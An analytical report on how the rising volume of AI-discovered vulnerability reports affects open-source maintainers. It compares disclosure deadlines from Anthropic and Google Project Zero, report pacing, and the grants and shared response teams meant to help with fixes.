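Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2024) surveyed 80 maintainers between April and July 2024 for *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management*, and interviewed 22 of them. All worked on projects with at least one published vulnerability. Forty-nine had no funding for the project, and 51 had no background in security. When asked to list their difficulties, 36 named problems with other people's software, such as waiting for a fix to a library their own project uses. Lack of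 understanding was named by 35, lack of time by 25 and lack of resources by 23.

Only seven of the 80 respondents mentioned developing a patch as a problem, though maintainers later told Anthropic they needed more time to do this. That number is probably too low, because people answering an open question write down what comes to mind and may leave out other problems. Seven of the 22 interviewees also raised the problem.

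One interviewed maintainer already had something like the arrangement that maintainers may have wanted from Anthropic. Once or twice a year, a company sent the project a batch of vulnerability reports, waited for the fixes before publishing, and later sent more. The maintainer was surprised by what the company could find and never complained, saying, "Be grateful, you know?", but also told the researchers that there was too little time to deal with every vulnerability quickly. A busy maintainer can evidently welcome a batch of reports if the sender is willing to wait for the fixes.

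Ayala, Ngo and Garcia's *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2025), from the same research group, studied maintainers who had handled reports from people seeking rewards, mostly through a website called huntr. Ninety maintainers rated twelve challenges, and the researchers turned the ratings into scores that add up to 1. Pressure from reporters to review quickly scored 0.113 and the time that reviews take scored 0.066, so a maintainer had about a 63 per cent chance of rating the pressure above the time (0.113 divided by the sum of the two scores).

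One interviewee worried that a reporter who got no immediate reply might publish the vulnerability or exploit it. A disclosure deadline puts similar but milder pressure on maintainers, even if the reporter is polite and isn't after money. Difficulty in testing a fix (0.112) scored well above difficulty in finding one (0.079), so some of the time that maintainers wanted for "designing" patches may have been for testing them.

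Duplicate reports ranked second to last, with a score of 0.043, but two years later they were a serious complaint. In May 2026, Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same vulnerabilities.

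### AI in 120,918 public bug reports

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI's effect on this work, covers 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The researchers picked 100 projects at random from 376 popular, active ones on GitHub and added the Linux kernel. A language model read each report and its discussion, then labelled how the reporter had used AI, whether maintainers accepted the bug and what they did about it. A second model repeated the labelling, and three people settled the disagreements. This procedure could miss mistakes that both models made.

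The study separates bugs that AI found from bugs that a person ran into and then used AI to diagnose, reproduce or describe. Reports involving AI rose from 0.7 per cent of all reports in 2024 to 8.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Most of these reports described bugs that people had found, but the number of bugs that AI found grew from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

These are minimum figures, because the study's models could usually detect AI use only if somebody mentioned it. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, about one in five contributors never disclosed their AI use, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). The study's comparison group must therefore include some AI reports, so the real differences are probably larger than the measured ones.

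| Type of report | Valid | Invalid | No clear verdict | Valid, of those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the bug (396) | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| A person found it and used AI (2,508) | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| No known AI involvement (117,918) | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

The last column makes AI reports look better than they were. They were concentrated in certain projects and in recent months, so Liu and colleagues also compared them with other reports to the same project in the same quarter. There, maintainers were 10.9 percentage points less likely to confirm a bug that AI had found. Among reports with a verdict, though, the share judged valid was only 3.7 points lower for AI, a difference that could be due to chance. AI-found bugs seem to have been confirmed less often mainly because maintainers were less likely to rule on them at all.

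Reports involving AI improved. The share with all the information a maintainer needs rose by 5.4 percentage points a quarter, and among those with a verdict, the share found valid rose by 4.9 points. curl's confirmation rate recovered over part of the same period. But the share of reports without a clear verdict grew from 43 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2026. If maintainers mostly left doubtful reports without a verdict, the rise in validity overstates the improvement.

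#### Reproducers and proposed fixes

Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 reproducers that reporters said AI had made (23.5 per cent), compared with 5.1 per cent of the others. Because 34 is a small sample, the true rate for AI-made reproducers could be quite different, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The study also found that reports in which AI had helped with reproduction or testing had 2.25 times the odds of being judged valid. That would raise an even chance to 69 per cent. The two findings are compatible, because a reporter who runs an AI-written test and sees the program fail has good evidence of a bug, while one who pastes in the test without running it gives the maintainer another thing to check. Using AI to write the report made no detectable difference to validity.

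Even when maintainers had confirmed a reported bug, they rejected or corrected the proposed fix about a third of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested their own advice by submitting 53 reports of AI-found bugs. Before sending each one, they reran the reproducer on the latest version of the software and checked that they weren't misusing it. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not clearly ruled on the other 14. The result is encouraging, but all 53 bugs came from fuzzing, which tends to produce a concrete failure to show the maintainer. Many AI findings start instead with a model reading the code and flagging a possible problem.

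### Whether fewer actions mean less work

To estimate effort, the study counted six kinds of action in maintainers' replies during the first 30 days: requests for information, checks for duplicates, attempts to reproduce the bug, investigations of the code, suggested fixes and tests of patches. A report with no known AI involvement received two such actions on average. Compared with similar reports, reports of bugs that a person had found and described with AI's help received 0.46 more actions, and reports of bugs that AI had found received 0.93 fewer.

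Most of the additional actions were attempts to reproduce the bug or investigate the code. Maintainers also asked these reporters for more information, although the initial reports were more complete. Liu and colleagues think maintainers were trying to separate what the reporter had seen from what the AI had guessed.

The drop for AI-found bugs seems to reflect neglect more than clear reports that needed less work. If the reports had been easier to handle, maintainers should have asked fewer questions but suggested about as many fixes. Instead, they did less of nearly everything, and checking and fixing fell the most. They closed 160 AI-found reports within 90 days, 96 of them without a clear verdict, and 71 of those 96 had no follow-up comment.

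The researchers also found that under 20 per cent of reports of AI-found bugs got any reply within 30 days. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the 38 per cent that eventually got a verdict, unless many verdicts came late. They attribute the lack of replies to the fact that about half of these bugs were found by reading code, so no user had complained about them, and often no person was available to answer questions.

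Neither count measures hours. If a maintainer spends an evening on a report and closes it without comment, this measure records no action, and it counts a request for a version number the same as two days of debugging. Stenberg says that better reports take longer at curl, so a short discussion there could easily involve a lot of work.

Ignoring a report is also riskier when it describes a vulnerability and has a deadline. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 71 per cent of Anthropic's reports, far more than the share of public AI-found reports that got a reply within 30 days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's has no time limit. Still, maintainers apparently felt less free to ignore Anthropic, so each of its reports probably took more of their time than a public one did.

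### Public bug reports and private vulnerability reports

Most vulnerability reports arrive through private channels, which Liu and colleagues could not see. Of the 80 maintainers in Ayala and colleagues' 2024 survey, 50 used a private email address or mailing list for vulnerability reports, 20 used GitHub's private reporting, and nine accepted reports in public.

In the public trackers, AI's share of reports grew but the total number stayed fairly stable. Private reports could still rise sharply. OpenSSL's security team told Infosecurity Magazine in August that it had gone from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. An AI finding can also be easy to handle. In one of the study's public reports, from March, somebody using Claude noticed that a check in OpenSSL's code was the wrong way round. A maintainer apologised for a copying mistake and promised a fix and a test.

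The study found 372 AI-found bugs across 101 projects in nine months of 2026, fewer than four per project. Anthropic alone had sent nearly twice as many per project by November. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a separate GitHub and Microsoft pilot that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked private reports for just six projects.

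The sample also leaves out the projects most likely to have struggled. To qualify, a project had to be among the 100 most popular in its programming language and have received at least 500 public reports or requests since January 2024. A small library with one volunteer would rarely meet either condition, even if millions of people used it inside other software.

### Time, pay and burnout

The Linux Foundation's October 2026 survey asked maintainers directly about their workload, but mainly about code submitted to their projects. Carter (2026), in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, reports that maintainers estimated 25 per cent of these submissions were low-quality AI work, or 31 per cent in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those larger projects, 64 per cent of maintainers said AI-assisted submissions had made reviews take longer. Burnout had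 replaced code quality as maintainers' main worry.

The largest projects complained most, which is a little surprising because they have more people to share the work. Popular projects presumably attract more careless submissions. Anthropic's reports may not follow this pattern, because the company chooses what to scan and could find as many vulnerabilities in a volunteer's project as in a famous one.

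AI may save maintainers some time. Respondents who used it estimated that it halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40 per cent, though about one in five said it slowed them down on the most complex tasks. Help Net Security reported that three in four maintainers used AI to help check submissions. In the bug reports that Liu and colleagues studied, only 3.4 per cent of maintainers' replies in 2026 openly involved AI, so maintainers probably don't mention most of this help.

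No 2026 survey seems to have asked maintainers how many vulnerability reports they receive or how many hours each one takes. Linux Foundation Research lists another 2026 study on AI and software security, but it covers practitioners and security teams. The best figures on time and pay come from a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to keep their projects secure.

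Sixty per cent of Tidelift's respondents were unpaid, the same share as in 2023. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* (2024) reports that 53 per cent of paid maintainers had several people reviewing code and 66 per cent had a plan for handling vulnerability reports, compared with 27 and 43 per cent of unpaid maintainers. Tidelift had a commercial interest in showing that pay improves security, and paid maintainers may work on larger projects. But the figures suggest that many volunteers had neither a second reviewer nor a plan when the AI reports began to arrive.

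Unpaid maintainers spent 10 per cent of their time on security and paid maintainers spent 13 per cent, according to OpenNET's *Итоги опроса более 400 мэйнтейнеров открытых проектов*, a Russian summary of the survey. A volunteer with ten hours a week for a project would therefore have about 13 hours for security in a 90-day window, enough for one to six reports at the rate Robinson gave Axios. The volunteer could find more time by giving up work on new features, which took 35 per cent of maintainers' time in the survey.

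## The case for slower reports, shorter deadlines and more help for maintainers

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it will give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious bug reported in 2027 before it publishes the details. Six months earlier, it had revealed that some maintainers wanted its reports to arrive more slowly. A volunteer with about 13 hours for security work in 90 days has a little over four hours in 30. Along with the deadline, Anthropic promised to keep pacing its reports and offered maintainers free help, but these three measures can work against each other.

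### Slower reports

The case for slowing down rests on the claim that a project can fix only so many bugs a month, however many it knows about. Anthropic's dashboard gives this some support, because the rate of patches barely changed when reports sped up in the autumn of 2026. Reports that produce no extra fixes can still do harm, because reading them takes time from patching and the most dangerous bug may be in a report nobody has opened yet. Maintainers facing a dozen deadlines are also more likely to ship a patch they haven't tested properly.

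But a bug that Anthropic hasn't reported also stays unfixed, because the maintainers can't start on a patch, and an attacker may find it in the meantime. Whether slower reporting leaves users worse off depends on what would have happened to the report if Anthropic had sent it immediately.

In a hypothetical case, a project patches four bugs every 30 days. Anthropic knows of twelve serious bugs in the project's code and sets a 30-day disclosure deadline.

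| | All 12 sent on day 0 | Four sent every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Patched by day 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Patched by day 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Patched by day 90 | 12 | 12 |
| Published without a patch | 8 | 0 |
| Longest wait in Anthropic's queue | None | 60 days |

The patches come out on the same days whether Anthropic sends the reports all at once or four at a time. If it sends them all at once, eight bugs become public on day 30 without a patch. Attackers then have access to the details of four of them for up to a month before the fix, and of the other four for up to two months. If Anthropic sends four at a time, every bug is patched by its deadline and its details stay private until then, but the last four bugs sit in Anthropic's queue for 60 days before the maintainers hear of them.

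The example makes pacing look better than it is by treating all twelve bugs as equally urgent. Maintainers cannot rank bugs they have not seen, so Anthropic has to choose the order for them, partly using severity ratings that maintainers often reject. If the worst bug is in the last batch, maintainers will patch it in the third month when they could have patched it in the first. A maintainer who could see all twelve might also notice that five have the same cause and fix them together, or switch off a rarely used feature until there was time to repair it.

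One compromise would be to send all twelve reports at once but start the deadlines four at a time. The maintainers would have to skim the whole batch, but they could choose what to fix first. Anthropic already does something close to this with OSS Scanner, since the 90-day period for a finding doesn't begin until it has been validated.

OpenAI's own policy, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), goes further by leaving the timing of disclosure open by default, because OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to fix. It kept the right to publish when it saw a public interest in doing so.

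The usual objection to open-ended timing is that fixes get delayed, as Google found when it let software makers choose the date. But most of those software makers were companies that could move engineers onto a problem once a deadline made it embarrassing, while an unpaid maintainer has no staff to reassign. A deadline can change what a volunteer works on first, but it can't give them more time.

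### Anthropic's deadlines for 2027

Anthropic announced its new deadlines on 16 November, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). They apply to reports made from 1 January 2027, and reports already open on that date keep the old terms.

| | Reports made in 2026 | Reports made from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
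| Lower severity | 90 days | 45 days |
| Bugs under active attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Referral to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic may still give maintainers another 14 days if they are making progress on a fix, and it will agree on a separate timetable for bugs that need a change to an internet standard or affect software that is hard to update. If a maintainer disputes a severity rating, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. A project would therefore gain 15 days by showing that a "high" bug is really medium, but someone has to find the time to assess it first.

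Anthropic is also giving maintainers 30 more days on serious bugs that had already passed the 90-day deadline without publication, after which it will publish the reports on its dashboard. The first of these extensions runs out in mid-December 2026. Anthropic did not say how many bugs this covers. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these bugs have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Some may belong to projects that ignored the reports, and others to projects that were trying to fix the bugs but couldn't keep up.

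The change may feel bigger to maintainers than a cut from 90 days to 30, because Anthropic had let many reports run past 90 days and now intends to enforce the shorter deadline.

Anthropic reasoned that the 90-day window depended on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug soon. It thinks AI has overturned both assumptions.

#### Whether fixes have become faster

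Models can draft patches, but *SoK* (2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, found no noticeable change overall in the time between a report and a fix. Google's Chrome browser took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. So even with Google's paid engineers, Chrome took more than 30 days to fix at least half of these flaws this year.

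Chrome was quicker to fix bugs when the report named an AI system as the finder, taking 16 to 26 days. This gives some support to Anthropic's argument, though those reports may have described easier bugs or included better evidence. At curl, the serious bug from September took about a month to fix, even with an early release. A well-run project can meet a 30-day deadline for one serious bug if it treats the bug as urgent.

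#### Whether other people find the same bugs

The value of keeping a bug secret depends on the chance of rediscovery, meaning that somebody else finds it independently. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding any given bug in the invented project. A bug that waits 60 days then has about a 10 per cent chance of being found by an attacker, whether its report is in Anthropic's queue or unread in the maintainers' inbox. If Anthropic publishes the bug without a patch, every attacker can learn of it that day.

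Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but its post gives no rate. Its ledger doesn't supply one either, because the duplicates there match Anthropic's own findings.

Garrity's count of 18 bugs that were patched before Anthropic reported them is more useful. They made up roughly one in eleven of the bugs that the ledger marked as fixed in September. Somebody else had presumably found them, or had fixed them by accident while changing the code. The share across all reports could be lower, since the one-in-eleven figure covers only bugs that have a patch.

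Defenders clearly do report the same bugs, as Torvalds found with the kernel's mailing list. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a shared team for handling vulnerabilities in open-source software, and it had thousands of reports within two months. Christopher Robinson, its chief technology officer, estimated that 30 per cent were duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. But companies scanning the same famous projects with similar models ought to find many of the same bugs, and attackers may be looking elsewhere.

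*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether cheap models could find real vulnerabilities that AI systems had already discovered. The researchers gave the affected files to ten models, five of them with downloadable weights. Together, the models found most of the vulnerabilities, although no single run did. Repeating the scan helped, and so did switching between models, because they missed different vulnerabilities.

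Giving the models the right files made the task much easier than searching a whole project. But an attacker can afford many attempts, since the models cost at most $1.50 per million tokens of input, or very roughly 750,000 words. The study makes rediscovery by attackers look feasible but doesn't show how often it happens.

The Linux kernel offers a hint that there may be too many bugs for everyone to keep finding the same ones. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI scanned the kernel with an unreleased model in mid-October and produced 948 working attacks that turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. During the ten days of the scan, other contributors patched more than 100 other bugs of the same kind. Hackaday does not give the number of OpenAI's findings that someone else had also reported, which is needed to measure the overlap.

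Attackers sometimes try to exploit a flaw before it is published. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit a serious flaw in the programming language PHP on 17 October, four days before its publication. Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew of the flaw. The attacker may have found it independently, but the details could also have leaked from somebody preparing the fix.

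Anthropic is probably right that rediscovery is becoming more common. How often attackers rediscover bugs matters most for the deadline, but this remains unclear. Publishing a bug before there is a patch at least warns the people at risk if attackers already know about it, but otherwise it reveals the bug to attackers.

A warning helps only people who can act on it. Anthropic's Xinyang Ge had reported another kernel bug, which let a remote attacker take over some servers. The kernel developers released their fix in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat had still not shipped it to their users at the end of the month. An administrator who read about the bug could turn off the affected networking feature with one setting and restart the programs that used it, but a small business with no administrator would have had to wait. Hackaday had seen no large-scale attacks by 6 November, although the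 security researcher Marcus Hutchins had noticed scanning that seemed intended to find vulnerable machines.

### Google Project Zero's timetable and the critics

Three days before Anthropic's post, Google Project Zero announced that it would also move to a 30-day deadline, but more slowly. According to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), Project Zero now publishes every bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. It will shorten this period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

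It also dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a bug from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details afterwards gives users a false sense of secrecy. *SoK* reports that the time between publication and attack has not shortened noticeably, which suggests that attackers are not yet using this ability very widely. Anthropic kept a wait after the patch but cut it to 30 days.

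Project Zero asked the software makers it reports most bugs to about shortening its deadlines faster. They worried that an immediate cut would expose unfixed bugs to attackers while they were still improving their processes. They also expected tight deadlines to make them fix Project Zero's bugs before worse ones reported by other people. And some companies might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that a gradual change was safer for now.

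All three worries apply at least as strongly to volunteers, yet Anthropic is cutting its deadline for serious bugs all at once, with about six weeks' notice. It does allow extensions and promises to pace its reports, which is a partial defence. Project Zero has ended the grace period for makers with a patch nearly ready, because it now finds several bugs a week in products where it once found a few a year and can no longer negotiate over each one.

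The two also disagree about severity. Silvanovich thinks every report should have the same deadline, because a bug's severity affects how much damage an attack would do but not how likely attackers are to find the bug. Silvanovich is right about discovery, but maintainers who can't fix everything need some way to choose, and Anthropic's extra 15 days for lesser bugs let them start with the serious ones. The drawback is that when a project misses its deadlines, the most dangerous bugs become public first.

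Hutchins thought Project Zero's new policy would put more pressure on people who were already struggling. He predicted that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. He was criticising Google's policy, but the same objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's shorter timetable.

Silvanovich replied that volunteers were already meeting the deadline. Every bug that Project Zero had reported to a volunteer-run project in 2026 had a fix in less than 30 days, except one that took 31. This is the best evidence that the deadline is realistic for volunteers, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of Anthropic's reports by November, and many of those reports were much older than 30 days.

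The most likely explanation is a difference in the reports themselves. Project Zero says it reports only bugs of substantial severity and holds its reports to high standards of reproducibility and readability. Most of Anthropic's reports had no independent check, and many described minor bugs. Silvanovich did not say how many bugs her figure covered, but if each project received one or two, volunteers could have dropped everything to fix them. She also can't know what other work they put off. Her record shows that a volunteer can fix one well-reported bug within 30 days, but fixing thirty in that time would be much harder.

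Others defended the change, arguing that attackers don't wait. Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management tools, told ITPro that Google had taken away the "snooze button", and that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. He conceded that makers had a fair point about having to fix the wrong bugs first. Josh Bressers, who directs coordinated disclosure, thought teams already had more vulnerabilities than they could handle and that telling them to patch faster would no longer work. By then, VulnCheck had counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

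### Pacing under a 30-day deadline

In the invented project, a 90-day deadline would have made pacing almost unnecessary, because the maintainers could have received all twelve reports at once and finished the last patch on day 90. At the same rate of four bugs a month, they can safely take six reports at once with a 45-day deadline and only four with a 30-day deadline, a third of what they could have handled with 90 days. The 14-day extension would give them time to fix only one more bug.

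Pacing could completely offset the shorter deadline if Anthropic matched its reporting pace to each project's speed. In its November post, Anthropic promised to "continue to agree on a sustainable pace" before sending a project a large volume of findings, but it still did not define "large". For serious bugs, the threshold should now be about a third of whatever Anthropic had in mind under a 90-day deadline, but it has not said whether it changed anything.

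The threshold could be very low for small projects. At the rate Robinson gave Axios, the volunteer with four hours for security work in 30 days could handle two easy reports or half of a difficult one.

A pace that maintainers agreed to in January may also no longer suit them by March. When curl closed its inbox for July, a serious report sent on the first of the month would have gone unread until 3 August. Under the 2027 rules, Anthropic would aim to refer that report to an outside coordinator in mid-July and publish it at the end of the month. Anthropic offers extensions to maintainers who are engaged and making progress, but the curl team had deliberately stopped handling reports, so it wouldn't have qualified.

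The two promises are also in tension. Anthropic shortened its deadlines because it no longer expects a bug to stay private for months. But in November it was still holding thousands of confirmed vulnerabilities, which have no time limit because the deadline starts only when Anthropic sends a report. If other people are increasingly likely to find a bug while maintainers work on it, they are just as likely to find it while Anthropic waits to report it.

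Anthropic could answer, correctly, that reporting bugs faster would only start more deadlines than maintainers could meet. For the same reason, a shorter deadline gives a careful finder reason to hold more bugs back. Maintainers would receive a manageable number of reports and the public would see patches released on time, but more of the delay would happen before bugs are reported, where only Anthropic can see it. Publishing how long confirmed bugs wait to be reported, without naming the projects, would let outsiders check whether this is happening.

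### More help for maintainers

Deadlines and pacing divide up the time that maintainers already have. If projects could fix more bugs each month, much of the conflict between the two would disappear. Anthropic seems to agree that finding bugs is no longer enough. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (8 October 2026), it conceded that its partners' many discoveries had not yet reduced the risk sufficiently.

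#### Grants

In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic and six other technology companies and laboratories. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money. Alpha-Omega pays for security audits and places security specialists in open-source organisations, which is closer than most of these schemes to paying for working hours. A specialist who can check reports for a project saves its maintainers time, even if they have to approve the final patch.

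The fund is small for the size of the problem. Split equally among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November, it would give each about $18,000, perhaps enough for a month or two of an engineer's time. OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel alone used about $1.2 million in model credits, roughly a tenth of the fund. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel developer, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem, though he thought the foundation could help overworked maintainers process their reports.

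Amazon's Mark Ryland cited earlier Alpha-Omega projects as evidence that the approach works. These included fixes for critical vulnerabilities in Node.js and in PyPI, the main library of Python packages. Those results predate the 2026 grants.

Anthropic also gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation (2026) in April. The money helps pay for build systems, security processes and services that Apache's projects share. This may spare maintainers some routine work, but the announcement included no promise of a salary for any of them.

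#### A shared response team

Akrites could help more directly, because each member has to supply one to ten engineers as well as pay a membership fee. Its founding members, about 20 in all, include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and would together supply about 20 to 200 engineers. If those engineers worked only on the 4,458 Anthropic reports that had no patch in November, each would have between 22 and 223 to deal with.

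Francis Perron, who directs the response team, said on the oss-security mailing list in August that the team will normally check each finding, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before it contacts a project. The team would then do a good part of the work that maintainers do now. If 30 per cent of reports really are duplicates, maintainers would also have that many fewer to read.

Eli Schwartz, writing on the same list, did not welcome Akrites. He had heard that it would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" and publish its own version if a project didn't fix a bug fast enough. David Wheeler directed him to the official announcement, in which the Linux Foundation promises to send fixes back to each project on the maintainers' terms and to step in only when an important package has no active maintainer. Schwartz's worry is still understandable, because the announcement does not define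 "active", and a bank that wants a patch immediately may consider a volunteer who takes three months over it inactive.

In August, Robinson expected the system to start taking automated reports in September. Akrites does not appear to have published how many patches it has produced or how much time it has saved.

Other groups are hiring or organising engineers mainly to protect their own members. In Athena, run by the software company Chainguard, members pool the bugs they find and receive privately patched versions before the bugs become public. Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July, according to Infosecurity Magazine. IBM and Red Hat have assigned 20,000 engineers to a similar service called Lightwell. Both groups coordinate with the original projects, so maintainers may receive some finished fixes, but also thousands more proposals to review. Meanwhile, users outside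 these groups wait for the public version.

#### Model credits and free access

In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to a Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) lists three purposes: patching existing vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and designing software to rule out whole types of attack. The third could eventually reduce the number of reports, which neither pacing reports nor patching faster can do.

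The fund is nearly three times the size of the March grants, but the two are hard to compare. Credits pay for using Anthropic's models, not for a maintainer's living expenses. As The Next Web observes, they help projects that already have people to run the models. They also probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. There seems to be no public count yet of the patches the fund has paid for.

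Anthropic offers individual maintainers similar help. Those who qualify can get six free months of Claude Ultra, a subscription to its models. Security professionals can also apply for a version of Claude with safeguards that allow more defensive work, and critical projects can apply for free scans. Free access may save time on writing code, as maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey said it did. But six months is short for maintainers who expect AI-found bugs to keep arriving, and a free scan increases their work before reducing it.

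#### Suggested patches

Anthropic includes a proposed patch or temporary protection with its reports where it can. This offer best fits the reason it gave for the requests in May. Anthropic did not publish how often maintainers use its patches unchanged. Patch quality varied at curl, so a maintainer has to understand the bug before accepting the fix.

How much a good patch helps depends on where a project spends its time. Suppose the invented project has 40 hours a month and needs ten for each bug: three to check the report, three to write the patch, and four to test it and prepare the advisory and release. A perfect draft patch would save three hours per bug and raise the number of fixes from four a month to between five and six. The maintainers could fix ten a month if someone they trusted had also checked the reports. Even then, if Anthropic reported all twelve bugs on the same day, two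 would miss a 30-day deadline.
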